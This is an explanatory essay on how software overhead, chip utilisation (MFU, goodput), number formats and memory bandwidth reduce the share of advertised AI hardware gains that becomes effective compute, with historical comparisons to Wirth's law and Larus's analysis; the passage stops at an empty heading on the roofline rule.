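# How much hardware progress software overhead consumes, and what that means for effective compute

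## What is effective compute, and where does software overhead enter it?

Effective compute measures how much useful calculation goes into building or running an AI system. It combines the amount of hardware, its speed and the quality of the methods that run on it. Forecasters rely on it because AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs behind progress at the frontier, and puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year.

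Some of that growth comes from faster chips, but a model never runs at the full speed a chip's maker advertises. Software overhead is the part of that speed lost because of how programs, libraries and schedulers use the hardware.

### Operations, chips and tokens

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP count measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. Some papers write "FLOPS" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

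An AI chip is a processor with many arithmetic units that multiply large grids of numbers in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images; Google builds its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). In a 2026 analysis of the Chinese chip maker Huawei, the research organisation Epoch AI divides a chip into two core parts: the logic, which does the arithmetic, and the memory, which stores data and moves it into and out of the logic. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the data moves.

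A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs it on tokens to predict what comes next (the forward pass), then works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it needs only forward passes.

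The arithmetic that training requires is easy to estimate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, count about two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and twice as many in the backward pass. That makes six in all:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, $N$ counts only the active ones. In its guidelines on the EU's AI law, the European Commission (2025) uses the rule to calculate that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, but Erben and colleagues found only a 6% gap between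 the rule and a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule includes no property of the chip, because the same model needs the same arithmetic whether the chip is fast or slow and whether the programmers used it well or badly.

### From peak speed to usable compute

Peak speed is the FLOP/s that a chip's maker advertises for a given number format, meaning the number of bits each number takes. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers typically doubles a chip's peak but reduces precision. A chip reaches its peak only if its matrix units work on every clock tick and the clock runs at its maximum rate. Chips slow their clocks when they draw too much power or get too hot.

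Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) compares the arithmetic that the model strictly needs with that peak:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations required per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

Training a model with 70 billion active parameters takes 420 billion operations per token. If a cluster processes 950 tokens per second per chip, and each chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, the required work is 399 trillion FLOP/s per chip and the MFU is 40%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language-model training at 20% to 60%.

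MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU drops, because the chip is busy moving data. MFU also excludes repeated work. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and then calculate them again, which occupies the arithmetic units but isn't part of the computation the model needs.

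Both the numerator and the denominator of MFU can be unreliable. The numerator comes from a formula, which can be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54%, when the chips' own counters showed about 26%, because the training software had overcounted the model's operations. The denominator is the vendor's peak, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) considers an unstable baseline across systems because it depends on conventions about precision and test conditions. For example, dividing by a chip's 8-bit peak instead of its 16-bit peak halves the MFU of the same job. Lu prefers to count model-side work per joule of energy. The advertised peak is still the natural denominator for judging how much of an advertised gain survives,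 so long as the number format stays the same from one chip to the next.

MFU describes a job while it is running properly. Goodput also accounts for interruptions. It is the share of a job's running time that produces progress which is kept. Large training jobs periodically save a checkpoint of their state, and when a chip fails, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and loses the work done since. Goodput has no settled definition, and the nearest equivalent in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's clusters, is the "effective training time ratio". Allocation rate is the share of time that a chip is assigned to any job.

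Multiplied together, these give the compute that a chip really contributes:

$$\text{Usable compute} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{allocation rate} \times \text{goodput} \times \text{MFU}$$

In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) at Google use almost the same chain for the company's own TPUs, multiplying scheduling goodput, runtime goodput and program goodput. Scheduling goodput is stricter than an allocation rate because it counts only the time when all the chips a job needs are available together. A job that holds 990 of the 1,000 chips it needs contributes nothing to scheduling goodput, even though those 990 chips are allocated. The productive time at one stage becomes the total time for the next, so no loss is counted twice.

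Published utilisation figures often combine several kinds of loss. The European Commission offers a shorter formula, number of chips × duration × peak speed × utilisation, and assumes 50% utilisation when it estimates that 370,000 hours on H100 chips came to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That 50% has to cover every loss during the stated duration. Even within one project, the figure can depend on which losses are included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% MFU for pretraining in steady running, but an average of 18% once the warm-up after restarts is included. Multiplying the 18% by a goodput that also deducts warm-up counts that loss twice.

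### Algorithmic efficiency, and two meanings of "effective compute"

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency measures that reduction relative to a base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates it with a graph of capability against training compute, where an improved method shifts the curve left by the size of the gain. If a new method needs a third of the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ operations is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ operations with the old method. "Algorithmic" is a loose label, since better training data produces some of the gain. Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely around several times a year.

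With this factor the chain is complete:

$$\text{Effective compute} = \text{usable compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Heim and Koessler (2024) stress in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an amount of effective compute is meaningful only relative to a particular model and a particular measure of performance.

Many authors use the term without any allowance for utilisation. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and the factors behind that number are better hardware, more hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI's forecasting model, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, likewise goes from spending and price-performance to "physical FLOP", and from there to "effective FLOP" by way of algorithmic progress. Other authors do make a deduction. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, as *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises it,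 assumes that buyers get about one third of the peak speed they pay for. (Epoch AI's Huawei analysis departs from both habits. There the "effective" compute of a company is the on-paper speed of its chips times the number produced, with neither utilisation nor algorithms in it.)

Omitting utilisation causes an error when compute is calculated from chips, hours and peak speed. A calculation from parameters and tokens already accounts for it, because poorly used chips would have processed fewer tokens. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) defines effective training compute as an algorithmic multiplier times training compute in FLOPs. That is correct if the FLOPs are operations the models required, but too high if they are capacity the company bought. The problem tends to return in forecasts, because nobody can yet count the tokens of a training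 run in 2030, so forecasters fall back on the trend in peak speed.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress also leaves out software overhead. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They note that their efficiency measurements exclude some gains, including better GPU utilisation.

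### The level of a loss and its trend

Suppose a chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. Its owner keeps it assigned to jobs 80% of the time, and the jobs have 90% goodput and run at 40% MFU, so the chip delivers 288 trillion FLOP/s on average. Its successor has three times the peak and is assigned to jobs for the same share of the time, with the same goodput, but programs reach only 30% MFU on it.

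| | Older chip | Successor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.00 |
| Allocation rate | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Goodput | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| MFU | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Usable speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 288 | 648 | 2.25 |

A constant percentage loss lowers usable compute in every year but does not slow its growth, because growth depends on the ratios between generations, and a constant loss has a ratio of one. The older chip loses 71% of its peak, but the last column shows why this does not mean that overhead consumes 71% of hardware progress. If MFU had stayed at 40%, the successor would have delivered 864 trillion FLOP/s, exactly three times as much as the older chip, even though it would also have lost 71% of its peak.

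In the example, the fall in MFU from 40% to 30% reduced the gain in usable speed from 3 times to 2.25 times. Measured in doublings, the delivered improvement was 1.17 rather than the advertised 1.58, a loss of about a quarter. If MFU had risen to 50%, software would have added to the hardware gain, and usable speed would have grown 3.75 times.

Over a long period, falling MFU can reduce usable speed by a larger factor than rising MFU can increase it. MFU cannot pass 100%, so an increase from 40% can multiply usable speed by at most 2.5, which is less than one tripling of peak speed, and that gain is available only once. A decline has no such early limit. If MFU fell from 40% by a quarter with each of three successive triplings of peak speed, it would end at 17%, and usable speed would grow about 11-fold while peak speed grew 27-fold.

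### Inefficient code, physical limits and idle chips

People call all of the missing speed "waste", and the word covers losses with quite different remedies.

Some software overhead comes from inefficient code. The matrix units of a GPU work on tiles of fixed size, and when a matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the gap with zeros, which the chip then multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding adds 2% to 3% more operations on average for large, well-aligned matrices, and more than 50% for some small ones. They also report finding a 2.5-fold loss of efficiency in a job that trained embodied agents. Programmers can fix such faults on chips that are already installed.

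Chips without work are counted separately, in the allocation rate. A scheduler has to fit jobs of very different sizes onto chips in particular places, and the leftover chips may not suit any waiting job. Wongpanich and colleagues add that operators sometimes leave machines underused on purpose so that an urgent job can start at once. Better scheduling software helps with the leftover chips, but not when an owner has bought more chips than there are jobs to run.

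Hardware limits, above all memory bandwidth, also lower MFU. Suppose the older chip in the example can read 4 trillion bytes a second, and the model's arithmetic involves 100 operations for every byte. The arithmetic units then receive enough data for 400 trillion FLOP/s, which is 40% of the peak, however good the code is. If the successor triples the peak but reads only 9 trillion bytes a second, the same program runs at 900 trillion FLOP/s, or 30% of the new peak. Memory bandwidth then accounts for the entire fall in MFU, and for the speedup being 2.25 instead of 3, even though the software is no worse. Programmers can sometimes soften such a limit by reorganising the calculation to use each byte more, so the border between a physical limit and poor code moves over time. MFU doesn't separate the two, so a falling MFU doesn't prove that software overhead is growing.

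## Did software use up the hardware gains of earlier decades?

People complained that software wastes hardware gains long before AI chips existed. The best-known complaint is Wirth's law: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the Pascal programming language, published it in 1995 in *A Plea for Lean Software*. He credited it to his colleague Martin Reiser, offered it "with a touch of humor", and warned that such laws are too general to prove or refute.

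Let $H$ be the factor by which hardware has sped up, and $S$ the factor by which the work the machine does for the same task has grown. The task now takes $S/H$ times as long as before. Reiser's claim is true only if $S > H$, which means people wait longer on the new machine than they did on the old one. If $S$ is greater than one but smaller than $H$, the task still runs faster, but by a smaller factor than the hardware sped up.

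Wirth's figures fit the milder version of the claim better. He wrote that early text editors needed as little as 8,000 bytes of storage, and that by 1995 editors took 100 times as much, on hardware a thousand times faster. A program 100 times as large doesn't necessarily do 100 times the work, but even if it did, the newer editor would respond ten times faster.

Wirth blamed software's growth on vendors who adopt almost any feature users want, and on designs that build every feature into one block, so that each customer pays for all of them and uses a few. He thought time pressure was probably the main cause, because engineers with a deadline add code instead of simplifying it. To show that the growth was avoidable, he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote a complete system called Oberon in three years. Its core, with an editor and a compiler, took less than 200 kilobytes. But Oberon was small partly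 because its basic system showed only text and left out the pictures and icons that many users wanted.

The law holds literally in some cases. In a February 2026 essay, the programmer jmoiron recalls that Dan Luu used a high-speed camera in 2017 to measure how long computers took to show a letter after a key was pressed. The quickest machine was an Apple IIe from 1983. Modern computers run far more software between the keypress and the letter appearing.

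### Where the speed went

The most careful attempt to trace the gains is *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008), written at Microsoft. Larus reports that the best score of single-processor PCs on the SPEC integer test, a set of ordinary programs, rose 52-fold over about a decade. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, contributed little of that. Larus cites Todd Proebsting's estimate, known as Proebsting's law, that better compilers double a program's speed every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Over ten years that is a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 35 for the hardware.

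Benchmark programs stay the same for years, so their scores show how much unchanged software gains from faster hardware. They don't show how much more hardware new releases need. Microsoft's processor and memory recommendations for successive versions of Windows grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled every two years, so $S$ roughly kept pace with $H$ for Windows. The number of lines of code grew much more slowly, and Larus concluded that extra code used only part of the hardware gains.

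The later journal version of *Spending Moore's Dividend* examines the print spooler, which handles documents on their way to the printer. Its design was still similar to the one in Windows 95, but it didn't run 50 times faster on a processor that was 50 times faster. Oliver Foehr, a Microsoft developer, estimated that additions such as security and notification had slowed it by 1.5 to 4 times, and that richer printer drivers had slowed it by another factor of 2. The combined slowdown of 3 to 8 times would still have left much of the processor's speedup. But the image of a page had grown from 1 MB to 96 MB as printers moved from coarse black dots to fine colour, and memory speed hadn't kept pace with the processor. If printing time grows in proportion to image size, the larger image alone cancels the processor's speedup. By the logic of MFU, the larger image is extra required work rather than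 overhead, just as a larger AI model is.

Other overhead came from making software more convenient for programmers and users. Larus found that a program displaying "Hello World" took 20 to 30 times as much computation when it used a pop-up window instead of a line of plain text. Writing the program in C#, a newer language that manages memory for the programmer, instead of C++ multiplied the computation by only 1.5 to 2.2. Safety checks that stop a program from reading outside its own data added even less overhead, slowing Singularity, an experimental operating system, by about 4.5%.

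Larus calls his explanations hypotheses because nobody had systematically measured how software's use of computing resources changed over time. He does cite a study in which Arun Kejariwal and colleagues compared the SPEC programs of 2000 with the larger and more complex set of 2006. Instructions completed per clock tick fell from 1.65 to 1.29, a loss of about a fifth. Processors were improving by around 40% a year shortly before, so the extra complexity offset less than one year of hardware progress.

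### From four lines of Python to tuned code

Simple code can run far slower than its chip allows. Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues illustrated this with matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, in "There's plenty of room at the Top", a 2020 article in *Science*. They began with a few lines of Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run. Rewriting the program in C made it 47 times faster, and further tuning brought the total speedup to 62,806 times (Mytton, *Paper notes*). Hennessy (2020) broke the same speedup into successive gains of roughly 50, 7, 20 and 9 times on an 18-core Intel processor.

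A version taught at MIT splits the tuning into smaller steps. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) and the FastCode course slides (2024) both list these steps for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. This run differs slightly from the published one and ends with a speedup of 53,292 times.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous step | Total gain | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
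| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | about 41% |

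Every version does the same arithmetic, about 137 billion operations. Python is slow because an interpreter works out what each instruction means every time that instruction runs. Reordering the loops makes the program read numbers that are adjacent in memory, so it waits for data less often. Parallel loops spread the work over all the processor's cores. The divide-and-conquer version cuts the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory close to the arithmetic units. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

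Changing the language from Python to C accounts for a factor of only 18. The remaining factor of about 2,900 comes from C code that uses the hardware better, and more than half of the doublings in that factor come from using multiple cores and vector units. Processors have gained most of their speed from these since about 2004, when clock speeds stopped climbing. A program with plain sequential loops uses none of the added cores, so its share of peak speed falls with each generation even if the code stays the same. Larus optimistically estimates that a single core improves by 10% to 15% a year. If peak speed doubles every two years and a sequential program speeds up by 15% a year, the program's share of peak speed falls to an eighth of its initial value in a decade.

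Speedups of 50,000 times are not typical, and each can be gained only once. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from PyPy, a project that builds a faster Python, warns that the benchmark exaggerates speedups because Python is completely unsuited to the problem. Programmers who need to multiply matrices in Python call a tuned library such as NumPy, which PyPy found to be about 3,000 times faster than plain Python loops.

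### Why office programs stayed slow

Matrix multiplication is worth this much effort because nearly all the time goes into one short loop. Most commercial software has no such loop. Kanev, Darago and colleagues (2015), in *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, measured live jobs from thousands of applications on more than 20,000 Google machines over three years. In its summary of the study, the Computing Community Consortium (2015), an American research body, highlighted that individual programs had no significant hotspots and did far less useful work per clock tick than the SPEC benchmark programs.

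The jobs shared a layer of low-level chores, such as compressing data and converting it into a form that other machines can read. Kanev and colleagues call this the "datacenter tax" and put it at nearly 30% of processor cycles across the fleet. That is a large share for a company that pays for the machines, but eliminating the tax entirely would make the fleet only 1.4 times as fast, and some of the chores are unavoidable when thousands of machines cooperate. The figure also measures the tax's level rather than its trend, so it can't show that the tax was taking a growing share of each hardware generation.

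A developer who wanted to speed up office software would therefore have to improve thousands of functions a little, and seldom has a reason to try. Larus describes how developers postpone tuning until the code is nearly finished, then stop once it runs acceptably on an ordinary machine, even if it still uses twice the resources it needs. The next, faster machine then makes room for more features. An office program that jumps around in memory also spends much of its time waiting for data, because memory access times improved by about 7% a year, far more slowly than processors.

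Scientific programmers, by contrast, always had a larger problem to solve, so extra speed was valuable to them, and specialists could tune a few shared routines for everyone. Larus notes that computer games attracted similarly talented programmers, who worked extremely hard to get the last bit of performance out of difficult hardware.

### Unused code in AI frameworks

Developers build AI models with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are large collections of ready-made code. At first sight, these frameworks seem as bloated as the software Wirth complained about. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) found that PyTorch used 113 shared libraries, totaling 3,762 MB, to train a small image classifier. That is nearly 19,000 times the size of Oberon's core.

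Zhang and Ali-Eldin built a tool that records which functions a program calls on the central processor (CPU) and which routines it launches on the GPU, then blanks out the rest. They tested it on ten workloads across four frameworks, rerunning each program to check that the results were the same. Depending on the workload, 46% to 72% of the CPU code and 66% to 75% of the GPU code was unnecessary. More than 80% of the deleted pieces of GPU code were for other kinds of GPU. One PyTorch library included versions for six GPU designs, although any given machine needs only one.

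Deleting all this made almost no difference to long jobs.

| Job | Original time (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, running an image classifier | 8 | 44.6% |
| vLLM, running Llama 2 | 43 | 12.7% |
| PyTorch, training an image classifier | 179 | 2.3% |
| PyTorch, training a translation model | 200 | 1.1% |
| TensorFlow, training a translation model | 4,779 | 0.0% |

The saving averaged 2.6 seconds whether the job was short or long, because it came from loading less code into memory at the start. In a ten-day training run, 2.6 seconds is three millionths of the total time. Newer loading methods leave even less to save. On an NVIDIA H100, a framework that loaded GPU routines only when it needed them had almost no memory left to save.

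Start-up overhead matters more where programs start often. AI software usually travels in containers, packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 of them and found that unneeded material made up as much as 80% of some and increased the time to set up a machine by up to 370%. A service that adds machines whenever demand rises incurs this delay each time. A training job incurs it again after every restart, which lowers its goodput but not its MFU.

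The tool removes only code that never executes, so these results don't measure how fast the main computation runs. Zhang and Ali-Eldin suspect that TensorFlow also runs functions that contribute nothing useful, because it used more CPU code than PyTorch to train the same model. Their tool leaves such functions in place, and it would also leave the padding with zeros that Pedersen and colleagues measured in matrix calculations. The 0.0% in the table is therefore good evidence that unused code doesn't slow a long run, but it isn't evidence that the code in use is efficient.

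Software overhead can take a growing share of a job's time as chips improve. Zhang and Ali-Eldin cite earlier work on a "framework tax", an overhead that can reduce the benefit of new hardware. Suppose each step of a job takes 9 milliseconds of GPU arithmetic, plus 1 millisecond in which the GPU is idle while the framework prepares the next operation. A chip that is three times faster cuts the step from 10 milliseconds to 4, a speedup of 2.5 instead of 3, and the framework's share of the time rises from 10% to 25%. After another threefold improvement, the framework would take half of each step. Programmers can avoid much of this delay by queuing work ahead, so that the framework prepares one operation while the GPU is still busy with another.

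### What bloat buys

Defenders of slow code usually argue that somebody chose it for a reason. In an MIT lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) calls performance "the currency of computing", which programmers trade for properties such as reliability, clarity and portability. For example, one PyTorch library includes six versions of its GPU code, which take up disk space and add a second or two at startup but let one download work on many machines. Similarly, Python's simplicity lets researchers change a model in an afternoon, while the tuned routines underneath still do the arithmetic. Larus argues more broadly that nobody could write today's software with the handcraft that suited machines with 4 kilobytes of memory.

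This is a good defence of many particular kinds of overhead, but it doesn't cover overhead that nobody noticed. jmoiron thinks Wirth undervalued windows and icons, which opened computing to more people, but he still separates sound trades from bad ones. In his example of a bad one, a newspaper system's page templates sent hundreds of thousands of database queries per page, many of them identical, because a convenient feature hid the overhead. He sees the same mistake in the use of language models for trivial jobs, such as a personal agent that repeatedly queried a large model to check whether it was daytime yet, at $0.75 a time. MFU doesn't measure this kind of waste, so a chip could run at a respectable 40% while computing an answer that a clock would give for free.

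### How far the history applies to AI chips

An AI chip spends most of its time in a few matrix routines, so its programmers are in the position of scientific programmers rather than office programmers. Zhang and Ali-Eldin's measurements support this. Each of their workloads used less than a tenth of the functions in PyTorch's main library, and any two workloads shared at least 73% of the functions that either used. Speeding up one of those functions speeds up nearly everybody's program, and a company with thousands of expensive chips has a strong reason to pay for the work. Larus's cycle, in which developers stop tuning once a program feels fast enough, hardly applies to a training run that can always use more compute. That is also why later software often recovers speed on chips already in use.

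The routines that run on the GPU overlapped much less, by 6% to 42%. A new kind of model can therefore need routines that no specialist has tuned yet, and may run slowly until someone tunes them.

Two lessons from earlier decades carry over to modern hardware more directly than anything about bloat. The first is that memory improves slowly, which held back the Windows print spooler and can hold back a well-written matrix routine on a modern GPU. The second comes from scientific computing, and Larus credits it to Kathy Yelick, a researcher in programming languages for supercomputers. In that field's experience, every tenfold increase in parallelism requires a major redesign and rewrite of the software. A developer who goes from 1,000 chips to 100,000 therefore faces two such rewrites. Until they are done, utilisation can drop even if the old code was lean and fast on the machine it was written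 for.

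## How fast are AI chips improving, and how much of the gain exists only on paper?

The advertised peak speed of AI chips grows by roughly 60% a year, and peak speed per dollar grows by 30% to 50%. Both figures depend heavily on the number format and leave out memory, which has improved far more slowly. A developer who moves to the newest chip can therefore get much less than the advertised improvement, even with flawless software.

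### Speed, price and energy efficiency

Published growth rates for peak speed per chip range from 20% to 69% a year, even though they describe many of the same chips. Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives about 60% a year since 2015. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives 36% for speed in 16-bit numbers. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it estimated that the raw number of operations grew around 20% a year, with further gains from special matrix units and shorter number formats. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year across all of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, and 69% a year for the fastest GPU of each year.

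Much of the disagreement is about tensor cores, the matrix units that NVIDIA added to its chips in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core speed for every chip that has them. They argue that studies which keep that speed separate from ordinary 16-bit speed are 26 to 37 percentage points too low. Their choice makes sense for AI, because AI developers do nearly all their arithmetic on these units. But tensor cores were a one-time jump, so an average that includes their introduction is a poor guide to the next ten years.

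Price-performance is the more useful trend for anyone forecasting from a budget. Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Since 2023 the result has grown about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That figure depends on a single change of chip generation, because growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's chip generation of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's longer-run estimate is a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

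Profit margins also affect the figure. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while NVIDIA's GB300 has 2.3 times. If a larger share of spending went to Google's chips, the average would rise even if no chip improved.

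Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that energy efficiency doubles every two years. The November 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. In its own example, NVIDIA's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, or roughly 32% more each year. Progress at a fixed number format has been slower since the H100, which manages 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 of 2025 at 1,100 watts and 4,500 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Assuming it runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, it manages about 2.0 trillion FLOP/s per watt, a gain of only 13% a year over the H100.

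### Bit-operations

The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so a chipmaker can double the advertised speed by quoting the 8-bit figure. Epoch AI avoids this by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second in either format.

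Epoch AI's main example compares NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 with the GB300, the version of the B300 sold with NVIDIA's own CPU. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation and performs about 200 times as many bit-operations, or 37 times as many per dollar. Other ways of counting produce very different figures for the same two chips.

| What is compared | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Ratio | Ratio per dollar |
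|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest FLOP/s in any format (trillion) | 18.7 (16-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 800 | 146 |
| Bit-operations per second (trillion) | 299 | 60,000 | 200 | 37 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s (trillion) | 18.7 | about 2,500 | 134 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.73 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

FLOP counts that don't specify the number format can mislead, even in careful work. Epoch AI's overview states that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 and does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies a speedup of about 100. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, the speedup is 53, or about nine times per dollar. The larger figure would fit a comparison in which the H100 used a number format half as long as the P100's.

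A count can also be too low. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* plots 32-bit speed for every chip, which is consistent but understates what modern chips do for AI, since developers now train in shorter formats. Our World in Data says this in its notes.

Bit-operations still overrate the GB300. Its speed triples, rather than doubles, when the number format shrinks from 8 bits to 4, so its score is 50% higher at 4 bits than at 16. The earlier GB200 has about the same 16-bit speed and costs roughly 12% less by Epoch AI's prices, so a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets slightly less performance per dollar from the GB300. The GB300 took more than half of all AI chip spending in the last quarter of 2025, so its score affects the overall trend. Counting it at its 16-bit speed, and leaving every other chip in Epoch AI's quarterly data unchanged, lowers growth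 in performance per dollar from 49% to about 40% a year.

### Where the speed of each chip comes from

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a roughly thousandfold gain in the inference speed of a single GPU over ten years to four sources. Shorter number formats gave a factor of 16, specialised matrix instructions gave 12.5, and smaller transistors gave only 2.5. The remaining factor of 2 came from sparsity, a feature that skips zeros.

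NVIDIA calls this pace "Huang's law", after its chief executive. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it mixes 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones and gives nearly twice the rate of progress they find. The same calculation for the years since, using each chip's fastest format without sparsity, gives a very different mix.

| Source of the gain | Dally's decade to 2022 | H100 (2022) to GB300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
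| Shorter number formats | 16 | 3 |
| Specialised matrix units | 12.5 | 1.26, together with smaller transistors |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | included above |
| Sparsity | 2 | not counted |
| Larger packages | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7.6 |

The factor of 2 for packages comes from joining two large pieces of silicon into one processor, as in a Blackwell GPU. Manufacturers can't print a much bigger single piece, because the H100 is already close to the largest area their equipment can expose at once. Joining two pieces raises the speed of "a chip", but the buyer pays for and powers twice as much silicon. This explains much of the gap between growth per chip and growth per dollar. Only the factor of 1.26 comes from better silicon at an unchanged format, and some of that may be due to extra power.

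Measured in doublings, more than half of the 7.6-fold gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Chip designers made room for it partly at the expense of other users. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, has become slower on NVIDIA's top chips since the H100.

### When shorter numbers speed up training

A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so programs store a shared scale for each small block of numbers to match those values to the block's range. Running a finished model this way often works well because its parameters no longer change. Training is harder because each step adjusts the parameters by tiny amounts. In a common 8-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.125, so if a program added 0.001 to a parameter of 1, the result would round back to 1 every time. Developers therefore add the updates to a more precise copy of the parameters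 and round only the numbers that go into the matrix multiplications.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic speeds up training by less than the headline figure suggests. Suppose 90% of a training step's time goes to multiplications that run twice as fast in 8 bits, and the other 10% doesn't speed up. The step then runs 1.8 times as fast. If the lower precision also forces the developer to train on 10% more tokens to reach the same quality, the overall speedup drops to 1.65 times. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) doesn't capture that second loss, because its formula counts the extra tokens as required work.

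Developers have nevertheless made 8-bit training work at large scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 with 8-bit numbers in most of its matrix multiplications. In NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit multiplications on 10 trillion tokens matched a version trained with 8 bits. So the 4-bit speed of a GB300 can be a real gain for training, but only for developers who redesign their training around it. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to become widespread in past cycles.

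NVIDIA's tensor cores have a sparsity feature that can double their speed if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that counting this feature adds about 10 percentage points to the yearly growth in speed. Ordinary training doesn't produce zeros in that pattern, so most developers don't get this speedup.

According to Epoch AI's overview, number formats have little or no room to shrink below the 4 and 8 bits in use today. Shorter formats produced most of the recent headline gain, so that source of improvement is nearly exhausted. NVIDIA already quotes the headline speed of Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell, in its own 4-bit format, at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s. That is 51 times the H100's 16-bit peak, but only 3.3 times the GB300's speed at 4 bits.

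### The roofline rule

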